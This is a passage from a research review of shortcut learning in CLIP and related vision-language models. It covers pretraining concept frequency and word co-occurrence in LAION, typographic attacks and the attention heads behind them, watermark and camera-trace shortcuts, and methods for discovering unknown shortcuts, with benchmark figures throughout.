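The trend could also arise because common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues tested a model trained on a 200-million-pair version of LAION with the 50 million pairs most similar to test images removed. Its accuracy was much lower, but the trend remained. The trend also held for a model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs, and when they counted concepts only in captions or only in images.

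They also built *Let It Wag!*, a test set of about 130,000 photos covering 290 rare concepts. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 45.3% on it, compared with 75.5% on ImageNet. That drop of about 30 points is larger than the 20-point maximum they report in their text. Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because the set contains many aircraft models, snakes and songbirds that are hard to tell apart however many photos exist.

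Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, searched only captions, but handled words more carefully. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each class name, found every LAION caption that contained one, and used Llama 2, another language model, to discard captions that used the word in a different sense. For "tiger", this removes captions about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods. They too found that CLIP does worse on rare classes in most datasets. On ImageNet, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M scored 55.2% on the rarest fifth of the classes and 64.8% on the rest. On a food dataset, however, the same model did slightly better on the rarest classes than on the others (82.5% against 80.4%).

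Some errors on rare classes come from the name used for the class. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with the synonym that appears most often in the pretraining captions, for instance "cash machine" with "ATM". This raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 62.6% to 66.0%, and accuracy on flowers from 68.0% to 76.6%, without changing the model or the images.

### How much do the counts explain?

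By contrast, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP's accuracy on individual ImageNet classes is only weakly correlated with how often each class appears in the pretraining data. The correlation is weaker than for ordinary classifiers trained on unbalanced data, and it shrinks as the pretraining dataset grows.

Their explanation is that CLIP only has to tell apart the captions in the current batch. When a batch includes a rare class, many of the common classes are absent, so the model doesn't have to choose between them and the rare one. They tested this by training an ordinary classifier with a random subset of the classes at each step. Its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions.

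The two findings are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over many concepts with similar counts, which removes the scatter between concepts, so the averages can lie close to a line even when the count predicts little about the accuracy of any one class. Wen and colleagues suggest that much of the scatter comes from ImageNet itself, where some classes are harder than others and a few, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are nearly impossible to separate.

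Rarity does matter in extreme cases. Wen and colleagues took a dataset of about 450,000 captioned photos and cut some classes down to one image or none. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this data failed on those classes. It did much better with a text encoder from a larger CLIP model, which had already learned about them elsewhere.

### From single concepts to pairs

A count of one concept measures how rare it is but doesn't measure shortcuts. Suppose two datasets each contain 1,000 photos of polar bears, with 990 of the bears on snow in the first and 500 in the second. The count is the same, but snow is a much better clue in the first dataset. Rarity could still make a shortcut worse if it makes the model worse at recognizing the bears themselves.

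Counting how often two words occur together isn't enough either, because common words often meet by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here is an example with invented counts from a million captions, 2,000 of which contain "pond":

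| Word | Captions with the word | With "pond" too | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 4.6 |
| house | 20,000 | 200 | 40 | 1.6 |
| sparrow | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

"Duck" and "house" each occur with "pond" 200 times, but the link with "duck" is much stronger. For a model choosing between two classes, the useful quantity is the difference between two PMIs, because the frequency of "pond" cancels out:

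$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{duck},\text{pond})-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{sparrow},\text{pond})=\log\frac{P(\text{pond}\mid\text{duck})}{P(\text{pond}\mid\text{sparrow})}$$

In the example this is log 100, so a pond is 100 times as common in captions about ducks as in captions about sparrows.

### Word pairs in LAION-400M

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated PMI for pairs of words in LAION-400M captions. They used the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times. (Their formula divides by the number of distinct words instead of the number of captions. This shifts every value by the same amount, so comparisons between pairs still work.)

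They then chose 200,000 pairs, each with an ImageNet object and another word. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev made an image from each caption. One image shows a blueberry muffin on the stock of a rifle. Relative to chance, "banana" and "breakfast" appear together about 160 times as often as "muffin" and "rifle".

When naming the ImageNet object in an image, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Qu and Xie report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy, which must describe averages over many images. If PMI has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a 14-point gap implies a correlation of only about 0.07 between PMI and whether CLIP gets a single image right, so PMI is a poor predictor of individual errors.

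This may also explain a weaker result from a different kind of model. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used SCAN, a language task whose whole training set is known, and found that frequency and co-occurrence were only weakly associated with correctness. It compared the counts with individual right and wrong answers, which are much harder to predict than averages.

An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, since it also learned from a limited set of images. Qu and Xie therefore ran a second test, in which they pasted a small picture of another object at a random position on real ImageNet photos. The pasted picture was at most 10% of the size of the photo. The accuracy gap between high-PMI and low-PMI pairs was 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. The main object always came from a real photo, so bad drawings of it can't explain this gap.

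This is the best evidence so far that co-occurrence in LAION affects CLIP's answers, but it doesn't isolate shortcuts. Words with a high PMI are often part of the object's name, as "golden" is of "golden retriever", or name a close relative of the object. Pasting in a close relative gives CLIP direct evidence about the class. We also can't tell from the gap whether related objects helped CLIP or unrelated ones misled it, because it compares two kinds of edited photo with each other.

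Fine-tuning CLIP on pasted photos reduced the gap on new pasted photos from 10 points to 1 but barely changed the trend on the generated images. The model therefore seems to have learned to ignore pasted objects without becoming less sensitive to co-occurrence in general.

Qu and Xie found similar trends in LLaVA, which gets its visual input from CLIP. With a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M, accuracy on questions about text in images was 15 points higher for questions with high-PMI words than for those with low-PMI words. With OpenAI's encoder the gap was 10 points, even though the counts came from LAION. Qu and Xie suggest that mostly the same pairs are common or rare in different web datasets. Udandarao and colleagues found a similar pattern for single concepts, whose frequencies correlated at between 0.63 and 0.97 across four datasets. LAION counts may therefore be usable in place of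 counts from OpenAI's private data. However, the gap with OpenAI's encoder could also arise because questions about unusual combinations are harder for any model.

### Combinations that never occurred in training

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, are more optimistic about unusual combinations. They tested CLIP on retrieval, which means finding the image that matches a caption or the caption that matches an image. From two standard test sets, they selected the examples whose objects had each appeared in the pretraining data, but never all together.

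CLIP did about as well on these examples as on familiar combinations when searching for images, and slightly worse when searching for captions. The frequencies of the individual objects predicted its success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}}=\left(f_1 f_2\cdots f_n\right)^{1/n}$$

An object with a count of 1,000,000 and one with a count of 100 have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with counts of 10,000 each. A single rare object therefore lowers the prediction a lot. The paper concludes that CLIP learns to recognize objects independently of each other, even though many objects usually appear together in training.

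This seems to contradict Qu and Xie, but the tests differ in two ways. First, Wiedemer and colleagues count a photo of a dog, a skateboard and an umbrella as new if no training pair contains all three, even if dogs on skateboards are common. They list pairwise counts as an open question. Second, in retrieval the caption can mention every object, so detecting the umbrella helps. In Qu and Xie's test, the model has to name one object and the other is a distraction, which is closer to Waterbirds. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their result to extend to objects and backgrounds, but they didn't test this.

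### What would we need to count for Waterbirds and CelebA?

Udandarao et al. and Parashar et al. both included CUB, the source of the birds in Waterbirds, but neither tested Waterbirds itself, so "waterbird" and "landbird" weren't among the class names they counted. Parashar et al. found that a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M correctly named 40.1% of birds from the rarest fifth of the species and 69.1% of the others. For a model trained on LAION-2B, the figures were 49.0% and 73.0%.

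So CLIP recognizes rare birds less well. This alone can't create a within-class gap on Waterbirds, but it could widen one. Using the most common synonyms barely helped with birds (63.8% to 64.0%). This suggests the usual species names already work about as well as their synonyms, but we can't conclude anything from it about "landbird", which is not a species name.

Counts for individual species can be badly wrong. Udandarao and colleagues give a count of zero for the Red-necked Grebe, a waterbird that many people photograph. The hyphen may have caused the search to miss it, or RAM++ may have failed to recognize the bird. They give a count of 9,489 for the Bank Swallow, but their method would also accept a caption about a swallow on a river bank.

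Counting "bird" together with "water" wouldn't settle much, because the question is whether water is more common with waterbirds than with landbirds. One number captures this. Let $n$ be the number of photos of each kind:

$$R=\frac{n(\text{waterbird, water})\times n(\text{landbird, land})}{n(\text{waterbird, land})\times n(\text{landbird, water})}$$

If the background is unrelated to the kind of bird, $R$ is 1. The total number of waterbirds cancels out, so $R$ measures the correlation and not how rare waterbirds are. The group sizes in the Waterbirds training set give an $R$ of about 359. For CelebA, with blond hair in place of the kind of bird and gender in place of the background, $R$ is about 15.

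With the same numbers for LAION, we could tell whether the web contains these correlations and how strong they are. If 80% of waterbirds on the web were on water and 5% of landbirds were, $R$ would be 76, which is weaker than in Waterbirds, but the background would still strongly predict the type of bird. Wang and colleagues made roughly similar background counts for CounterAnimal, but their samples were very small.

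For Waterbirds, people could label the backgrounds in a random sample of 200 LAION photos for each of the 200 species. Labeling these 40,000 photos would be affordable. A stronger test would paste every bird onto the same set of water and land scenes and compare the effect of water across species. If CLIP learned the shortcut from the LAION photos, water should push its answer towards "waterbird" more for species that web photos usually show on water.

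Most of the work for CelebA is already done. Girrbach and colleagues labeled the gender of people in LAION-400M and generated a written description of each person. Their published examples mention hair, such as "short dark hair". Someone could search the descriptions for blond hair and count the matches by gender label. They would need to check a sample by hand, because the model that wrote the descriptions might be more likely to mention a woman's blond hair than a man's.

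### What caption counts miss

Captions are much easier to search than images, but they often leave out the background. A photo of a mallard on a pond may have the caption "mallard drake", and people who do mention the setting may do so because it is unusual. Counting words in captions could therefore make water look less typical of ducks than it is, even though CLIP could still learn the link from the images.

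Wiedemer and colleagues' data show roughly how much captions omit. The share of test examples that were new combinations of objects was 17% to 44% when they listed the objects from the captions, and 89% to 98% when they listed them from the images. They attribute the higher percentages to background objects that captions mention inconsistently.

Words with several meanings cause further errors, since a "crane" may be a machine and "blonde" may describe a beer. Udandarao and colleagues think such words partly explain why accuracy sometimes dips for the most common concepts, which include "bear", "watch" and "fly". Qu and Xie shortened each class name to its last word, so their count for a music speaker also includes people who give speeches.

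Frequency also correlates with other things that affect accuracy. Common objects may have clearer photos and more accurate captions, and many rare classes are species or aircraft models that closely resemble another class. Comparing the same class across models trained on different datasets would hold its difficulty constant, but its frequency varies too little between the datasets for the comparison to show much about the effect of frequency.

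Changing the pretraining data would be more informative. Researchers could train several small CLIP models on the same number of duck and sparrow photos, varying only the share of each bird's photos that show it on water. If the within-class gap on Waterbirds grew as the correlation between bird and background became stronger, that correlation would be a cause of the gap.

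## How does writing inside images mislead CLIP?

Captions often repeat words printed in the picture, though they often leave out background details such as the water behind a duck. For example, the caption for a book cover usually includes the title shown on it. CLIP can match such a pair by reading the text, without recognizing any object. When a user later asks it to classify a photo, it may choose the class whose name is written in the photo, regardless of what the photo shows.

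Reading text in images is a very effective way for CLIP to reduce its training loss. Reading a book's title could cut the loss for that image to almost zero, because few other captions in the batch would contain the same words. Recognizing snow helps less, because hundreds of captions could still fit a snowy picture.

### How common is text in LAION?

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on 1.99 billion images from LAION-2B. It found text in 54.6% of them. In 33.4% of all the images, at least one of the words in the picture was also in the caption. (The paper's introduction says that over 90% of captions share a word with their image, but its own counts give 33% of all images and 61% of those with text.)

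Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only what the picture shows, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Only what the picture shows, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the text and what the picture shows | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

By this count, text in the image matches the caption in about 40% of pairs. The text-recognition program probably gave a lower figure because it misses some words. For a fifth of the pairs, reading the text in the image is the only good way to find the right caption. The sampling error on this figure is less than 4 percentage points in either direction.

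LAION's filter kept only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.28, which probably increased these shares. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP gives higher scores to pairs in which the image contains words from its caption. Images with text had an average similarity of 0.336 to their captions, compared with 0.322 for images without text. Painting over the words that also appeared in the caption lowered the average to 0.299, while painting over randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.334. The repeated words therefore account for nearly two thirds of the amount by which the average for images with text exceeded the filter's minimum.

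Captions in Conceptual 12M repeat the text in their images less than half as often as captions in LAION-2B. Conceptual 12M, in which 37% of images contain text, was filtered with rules instead of a CLIP model. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

### Training with and without text

Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B and measured their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

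| Training images | Pairs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 12 million | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| No text | 12 million | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| All with text | 12 million | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Random sample | 3 million | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| All with text, none of it in the caption | 3 million | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| All with text, including at least 30% of the caption's words | 3 million | 3.1% | 2.9% |
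| All with text, including every word of the caption | 3 million | 1.2% | 1.3% |

A model learns much less about objects when the captions repeat the text in its training images, but text that the captions don't repeat does little harm. The models trained on images with text were also best at matching a word to an image of that word written on a plain background.

The drop in accuracy could come from the pictures rather than from CLIP learning to read. Images that contain the whole caption are often posters and book covers, which may show few of the objects in ImageNet. Maini and colleagues separated these explanations by adding artificial image-caption pairs to a small training set. Pairs with the caption printed on an unrelated picture did about as much harm as mislabeled pairs, while pairs with it printed on the correct picture were as useful as pairs without text. So the harm to ordinary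 accuracy seems to come from pairs with no useful picture.

This finding is the basis of their filter, T-MARS. It covers any text in an image with the average color of the surrounding pixels, measures the similarity between the covered image and the caption, and drops the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. The model then trains on the remaining pairs, with the original images. With a pool of 64 million LAION pairs and the same amount of training, the filter raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%.

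In the hand-sorted sample, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 image-caption pairs in which the caption matched only the text in the image, but kept 46 of the 96 in which it matched both the text and the rest of the picture. Training on those 46 still rewards CLIP for reading text in images, so better accuracy on ordinary photos doesn't show that a model trained on the filtered data would ignore a misleading word in an image.

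In *Less Is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed training images that contained text, then tested the model on ImageNet photos with misleading text added. It scored 68.8%, while earlier models all scored below 50%. Removing so many images also discards useful ones. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 107 million LAION pairs with no detected text, and it reached 52.6% on ordinary ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP scored 63.3%, but it had about four times as many training pairs.

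### From the iPod label to SCAM

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced the "typographic attack", which misleads CLIP by adding text to a picture. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read, and he suggested the attack after the team found that CLIP used text to classify images. In the best-known example, as The Decoder reported, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. It also classified a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture.

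These were individual examples from one model, a version of CLIP called RN50x4. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on a much larger scale. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The photos cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For comparison, the researchers made two more versions of each photo, one with the writing covered in the note's color and one with the word typed on the note.

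The model chooses between two names, the object's and the one on the note, so random guessing would score 50%. RN50x4 scored 98.2% with blank notes. With handwritten notes it scored 32.9%, choosing the written word about two thirds of the time.

Handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points across 99 CLIP models. Thirteen weak models, trained on the smallest datasets, lost almost nothing, while the other 86 lost about 30 points on average. One weak model, trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs, scored 88.1% with blank notes and 89.8% with handwriting, presumably because it could barely recognize written words. It would rank above the standard SigLIP ViT-B/16, which scored 81.4%, if the benchmark used only the handwritten photos. A benchmark of this kind therefore needs the photos with blank notes as well.

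Typed words lowered accuracy by 36 points on average, more than handwriting did. Among the models that scored above 90% with blank notes, typed words also caused an error on 95% of the photos where handwriting did. Researchers can therefore use typed words to find most of the failures that handwriting causes, but they will overestimate how common those failures are.

### Why some models are easier to mislead

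Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and the accuracy it lost. Training data mattered more. On photos with handwritten text, the same ViT-B/16 encoder was 39.7% accurate when trained with OpenAI's data, 69.2% with LAION-2B and 88.7% with CommonPool, a collection of unfiltered image-text pairs from the web.

The CommonPool models are the most informative because they show the effect of changing only the filter. The table gives accuracy on the photos containing handwriting. The second pool is about ten times as large as the first.

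| Filter | ViT-B/16, smaller pool | ViT-L/14, larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| LAION's rules | 79.2% | 74.9% |
| High similarity according to OpenAI's CLIP | 71.2% | 57.6% |

Keeping only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highest reduced accuracy by about 17 points in both cases. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that this filter passes the older model's weakness on to the new one, which fits the finding that CLIP gives higher scores to pairs with repeated text. LAION's rules made a difference only in the smaller pool. Filtering usually improves a model overall, so part of the loss might come from the filtered models also being better at reading.

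How well a model reads text also doesn't reliably predict how easily text misleads it. Lin and colleagues measured the average similarity between a word and a picture of that word for two ViT-B/32 models, and found 0.317 for OpenAI's model and 0.368 for one trained on LAION-2B. They take this as a sign that the LAION model is more biased towards text. But the LAION model scored higher on SCAM, with 74.7% against 60.8%. A model's answer depends on whether the image is more similar to the written word or to the object's name, so high similarity to the word alone doesn't determine the answer.

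The size of the patches an encoder divides the picture into may also matter. Among the LAION-2B models, ViT-B/32 was harder to mislead than ViT-B/16, whose smaller patches may show the letters in more detail. But the very large ViT-bigG/14 was also harder to mislead than ViT-B/16, despite having even smaller patches.

Multimodal language models can have the same weakness. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, which uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, scored 58.0%. The 34-billion-parameter version scored 84.9%, and GPT-4o scored 96.8%. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the prompt didn't help. Retraining LLaVA with an encoder that was harder to mislead when tested alone didn't improve its score either, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation.

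### Which parts of CLIP read the text?

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced much of the effect to a few attention heads. They pasted wrong class names onto photos from 100 ImageNet classes, then trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer of several OpenCLIP models. Information about the object built up gradually across layers, while information about the pasted word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, a classifier could identify the word over 99% of the time.

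To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photos and measured how much attention each head paid to it. CLIP builds the image vector from a summary token, which collects information from the patches. If $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from this token to patch $t$ of photo $x$, the head's score is

$$T_h=\sum_x \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)}$$

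Hufe and colleagues scored each attention head by how much of its attention falls on image patches with text. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, they switched off each one in turn by blocking its output to the summary token. They kept a head switched off if this improved accuracy on photos with pasted words and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by less than 1 point. In a ViT-B, this left 8 of the 144 heads switched off.

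| Model | Pasted words, before | Pasted words, after | Reading test, before | Reading test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

Switching off the heads recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the pasted words and changed accuracy on the ordinary photos by less than 1 point. It also worked on real handwriting, raising the ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0% on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photos with words on sticky notes. For a CLIP model that classifies photos of skin lesions, added text cut accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads restored it to 81.4%.

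The drawback appears in the last two columns, which show how often the model picked the right word from a short list when shown a picture of a word. The ViT-B lost more than half of its accuracy on this test. Hufe and colleagues advise against using these models for tasks that require reading.

In a simpler method, the researchers used a text detector to find the pasted words and blurred them before giving the photo to CLIP. This worked better than switching off the heads for all five models, by 11 points for the ViT-G, and hardly affected ordinary photos. But it needs an extra step for every image, and it tells us less about how CLIP works than the experiments on attention heads, which show that CLIP's reading and its mistakes depend partly on the same components.

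### Watermarks and camera traces

Text can be a shortcut even for a model that can't read it. Many ImageNet photos of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels used it to recognize cartons. In 2023 Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, which adds a similar watermark to ImageNet's test photos. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 was trained without captions, so it must have learned the watermark as a visual pattern. Photos of cartons in LAION have similar watermarks, so CLIP could have learned the same association from the web.

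*SwordBench* uses class names, such as "church", as watermarks. But its training photos are marked with their own class names, so the benchmark creates the correlation itself, as Waterbirds does.

Some traces in an image are much harder to see than writing. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested whether 47 image encoders record how a photo was taken and processed. Simple classifiers trained on image vectors from CLIP-type models could identify how a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized, with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet for the better models. Even when the researchers hid 95% of each photo, the vectors contained some information about the camera's manufacturer.

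These traces can affect recognition. Ramos and colleagues classified each test photo by finding the labeled photos most similar to it. When only photos of the wrong classes shared the test photo's compression settings, accuracy fell, and CLIP-type models were the most sensitive. When the researchers assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. So the traces do the most harm when they correlate with the classes, as with any shortcut.

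They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photo, a model had to find the other photo of the same object or scene among photos of different things. Some models were nearly perfect when the photos of different things came from a different type of camera than the given photo, but fell below 85% when they came from the same type.

CLIP's loss could reward the use of such traces if, for example, a website processes all its photos in the same way and writes similar captions for them. The traces may also persist because CLIP training rarely alters the colors or sharpness of images, so the model isn't trained to ignore them. When Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP models with random changes to color and blur, the processing traces became much weaker. They note that the lack of such changes can't fully explain the differences between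 models, because SigLIP is also trained without them but records less about compression.

These experiments compared images with other images, so they don't show how much camera traces affect zero-shot classification, where the model compares an image with a written description. The evidence that text inside images misleads zero-shot CLIP is much stronger.

### When is text a shortcut?

Reading the text in an image is often useful. A "bakery" sign is good evidence of what the building is, and some images, such as logos and slogans, are mostly text. Lin and colleagues measured this benefit with BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images. They pretrained it on 3 million image-text pairs, then fine-tuned it for each task.

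| Pretraining images | Questions about text in images | General questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 15.4% | 71.1% |
| All with text | 19.1% | 68.9% |
| No text | 13.7% | 71.2% |

Training on images that contain text improved answers about text but made general answers slightly worse. A developer who removes all such images gives up some of the model's ability to answer questions about text.

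Whether text in an image is a shortcut depends on whether changing the words would change the correct answer to the question. Replacing a shop's sign changes the answer to "what is this shop called?", so the text is part of what defines the answer. An apple with an "iPod" label is still an apple, so a model that uses the label to name the object is using a shortcut.

The label on a jar of sugar is a less clear case. It is usually right, and a person would rely on it too, but the correct answer depends on the jar's contents. By this test the label is a shortcut, though a sensible one when the jar is opaque. It causes an error only when it is wrong, just as water behind a bird causes an error only when the bird is a landbird.

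In SCAM, the clock is still a clock whatever is written on the note, so choosing "taxi" is an error. But the model can choose only between two short names, neither of which mentions the note. After the iPod example became known, some users found that CLIP made fewer of these mistakes when the descriptions mentioned the piece of paper. Better descriptions may therefore prevent some errors without removing the model's ability to read.

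### What Waterbirds and CelebA miss

Neither Waterbirds nor CelebA varies the text in its images, so a good score on either tells us nothing directly about this shortcut. It might still be a useful indirect sign if models that resist one shortcut tend to resist others. For three of OpenAI's encoders, we can check this by comparing the zero-shot results from Ye and colleagues with the SCAM results:

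| Encoder | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA worst group | SCAM, handwritten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 75.2% | 36.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 68.9% | 60.8% |

The ResNet-50 does best on Waterbirds and CelebA and worst on SCAM, while the ViT-B/32 does best on SCAM. Three models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the two ViT encoders are nearly tied on Waterbirds. But someone who chose among these models by their Waterbirds or CelebA scores would pick the ResNet-50, which written words mislead most.

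Correcting one shortcut can also make another worse. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a faint "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark that usually appears with one class. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these images, training it to ignore the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Training it to ignore the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. The original Waterbirds test would show the first correction as an improvement but would not detect the greater reliance on the watermark.

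This network learned both shortcuts from the benchmark's own training set, so the result may not carry over to zero-shot CLIP. To test CLIP without any training, researchers could print "waterbird", "landbird", a meaningless string of letters or nothing on each Waterbirds image. Comparing the meaningless string with no text would show how much accuracy CLIP loses from the presence of writing alone. Any further loss with the wrong class name would come from CLIP reading the word. Each bird would appear with every kind of text on both backgrounds, so the test would also show whether a misleading word lowers accuracy more when the background is misleading too.

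## How can unknown shortcuts be found?

A fixed benchmark tests only for shortcuts that researchers already suspect. They would think of printing words on the Waterbirds images, for example, only because they already know that CLIP responds to text in images. Even CounterAnimal, which bases its groups on a model's errors, tests only background shortcuts. Several newer methods start from a model and search for shortcuts that nobody has suggested in advance.

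### Searching inside CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, search the image encoder itself for shortcuts. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the encoder's output for each image as a sum of a few components from a long list, in this case at most 64 out of 30,000. One component might respond to construction machines, another to watermarks.

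They then estimate how much each component contributes to the similarity $s$ between an image and a class description. If $a_j$ is the activity of component $j$, its contribution is

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

This score approximates how much switching off the component would reduce the similarity. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring components, the similarity fell much faster than when they switched off randomly chosen ones.

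To find failures, they calculate how much each component usually contributes on photos that do show a given ImageNet class. Next they take photos of other things that CLIP still matches strongly to that class. They flag a component if its contribution to such a photo is more than three standard deviations above its usual level. For example, a component for machinery should contribute almost nothing to the class for the bird called a crane, so a large contribution is suspicious. Finally, people look through the photos with flagged components.

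The search found more than 220 failure cases in a ViT-B/16 model. The table shows the four kinds of failure and how much improving the wording helped with each. The last two columns give the change in the probability that CLIP scores a real photo of the class above a misleading one.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Adding templates | Longer class description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word ("crane") | 76 | +0.02 | +0.14 |
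| Compound noun ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Visual correlation | 57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two thirds of the cases come from the class name rather than from anything CLIP learned about scenes. A longer description helped with many of these but not with the visual correlations. This supports using a clearer description, such as the definition of a waterbird, to distinguish a vague class name from a shortcut.

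The paper doesn't make clear whether the 57 visual correlations include the 50 shortcuts that earlier work had found in ImageNet, which the researchers' test set also uses. The total of more than 220 suggests that they don't, since the other three kinds add up to only 175.

In a skin cancer case study, Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier on the image vectors of a CLIP model for skin lesions, and found that it used a component for reddish backgrounds as evidence against melanoma. To test this directly, they made the photos redder. The classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. This shows that redness affects the classifier's answers, but the change reddened the lesion as well as the skin around it, so the test doesn't isolate the background. The classifier also learned from labels, so it may have picked up the shortcut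 from them rather than from CLIP.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) looks for links between components in different layers. The researchers suspect a shortcut when the strength of a link doesn't match how often the two components are active together. To check that the links matter, they replaced the ten most strongly linked components for each of 50 ImageNet classes with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. When they did the same to random components, accuracy was 66%. This shows that the links help CLIP recognize the classes, but not that any of them is a shortcut. The paper's examples of shortcuts come from another model, which was trained on ImageNet labels.

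### Asking a language model for suspects

SpurLens, a method from Hosseini and colleagues, finds shortcuts without access to a model's internals. For fire hydrants, for example, it prompts GPT-4 to list 32 things that often appear in photos of them, such as a road, then uses further questions to remove parts of the hydrant and things that are hard to see. For each remaining cue, the object detector OWLv2 ranks a large set of hydrant photos by its confidence that the cue is present. SpurLens then tests whether the model recognizes a hydrant in the 50 or 100 photos at each end of the ranking, and reports the cue with the largest difference in accuracy between the two ends.

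The multimodal language model Llama 3.2 recognized 96% of the hydrants in street scenes but only 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. When applied to photos without the object, the same procedure finds cues that make a model report it anyway. A bird feeder, for example, was the strongest cue that made LLaVA report a bird that wasn't there.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the detector's output with human labels, and the two agreed on about 90% of the labeled photos. The researchers also recalculated the accuracy gaps for 20 pairs of object and cue using human labels. The new gaps correlated with the original ones at 0.99, so the rankings seem sound.

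Reporting the largest of many gaps exaggerates their size, as choosing the best and worst backgrounds did in CounterAnimal. To measure this exaggeration, the researchers put each object's photos in 16 random orders and took the largest gap that resulted. The table gives averages over objects, in percentage points. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, and HardImageNet consists of 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues.

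| Model | COCO, SpurLens | COCO, random | HardImageNet, SpurLens | HardImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

On COCO, random orders produce just over half of the gap, leaving a still substantial effect of roughly 6 to 10 points. For Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, random orders produce almost all of the gap.

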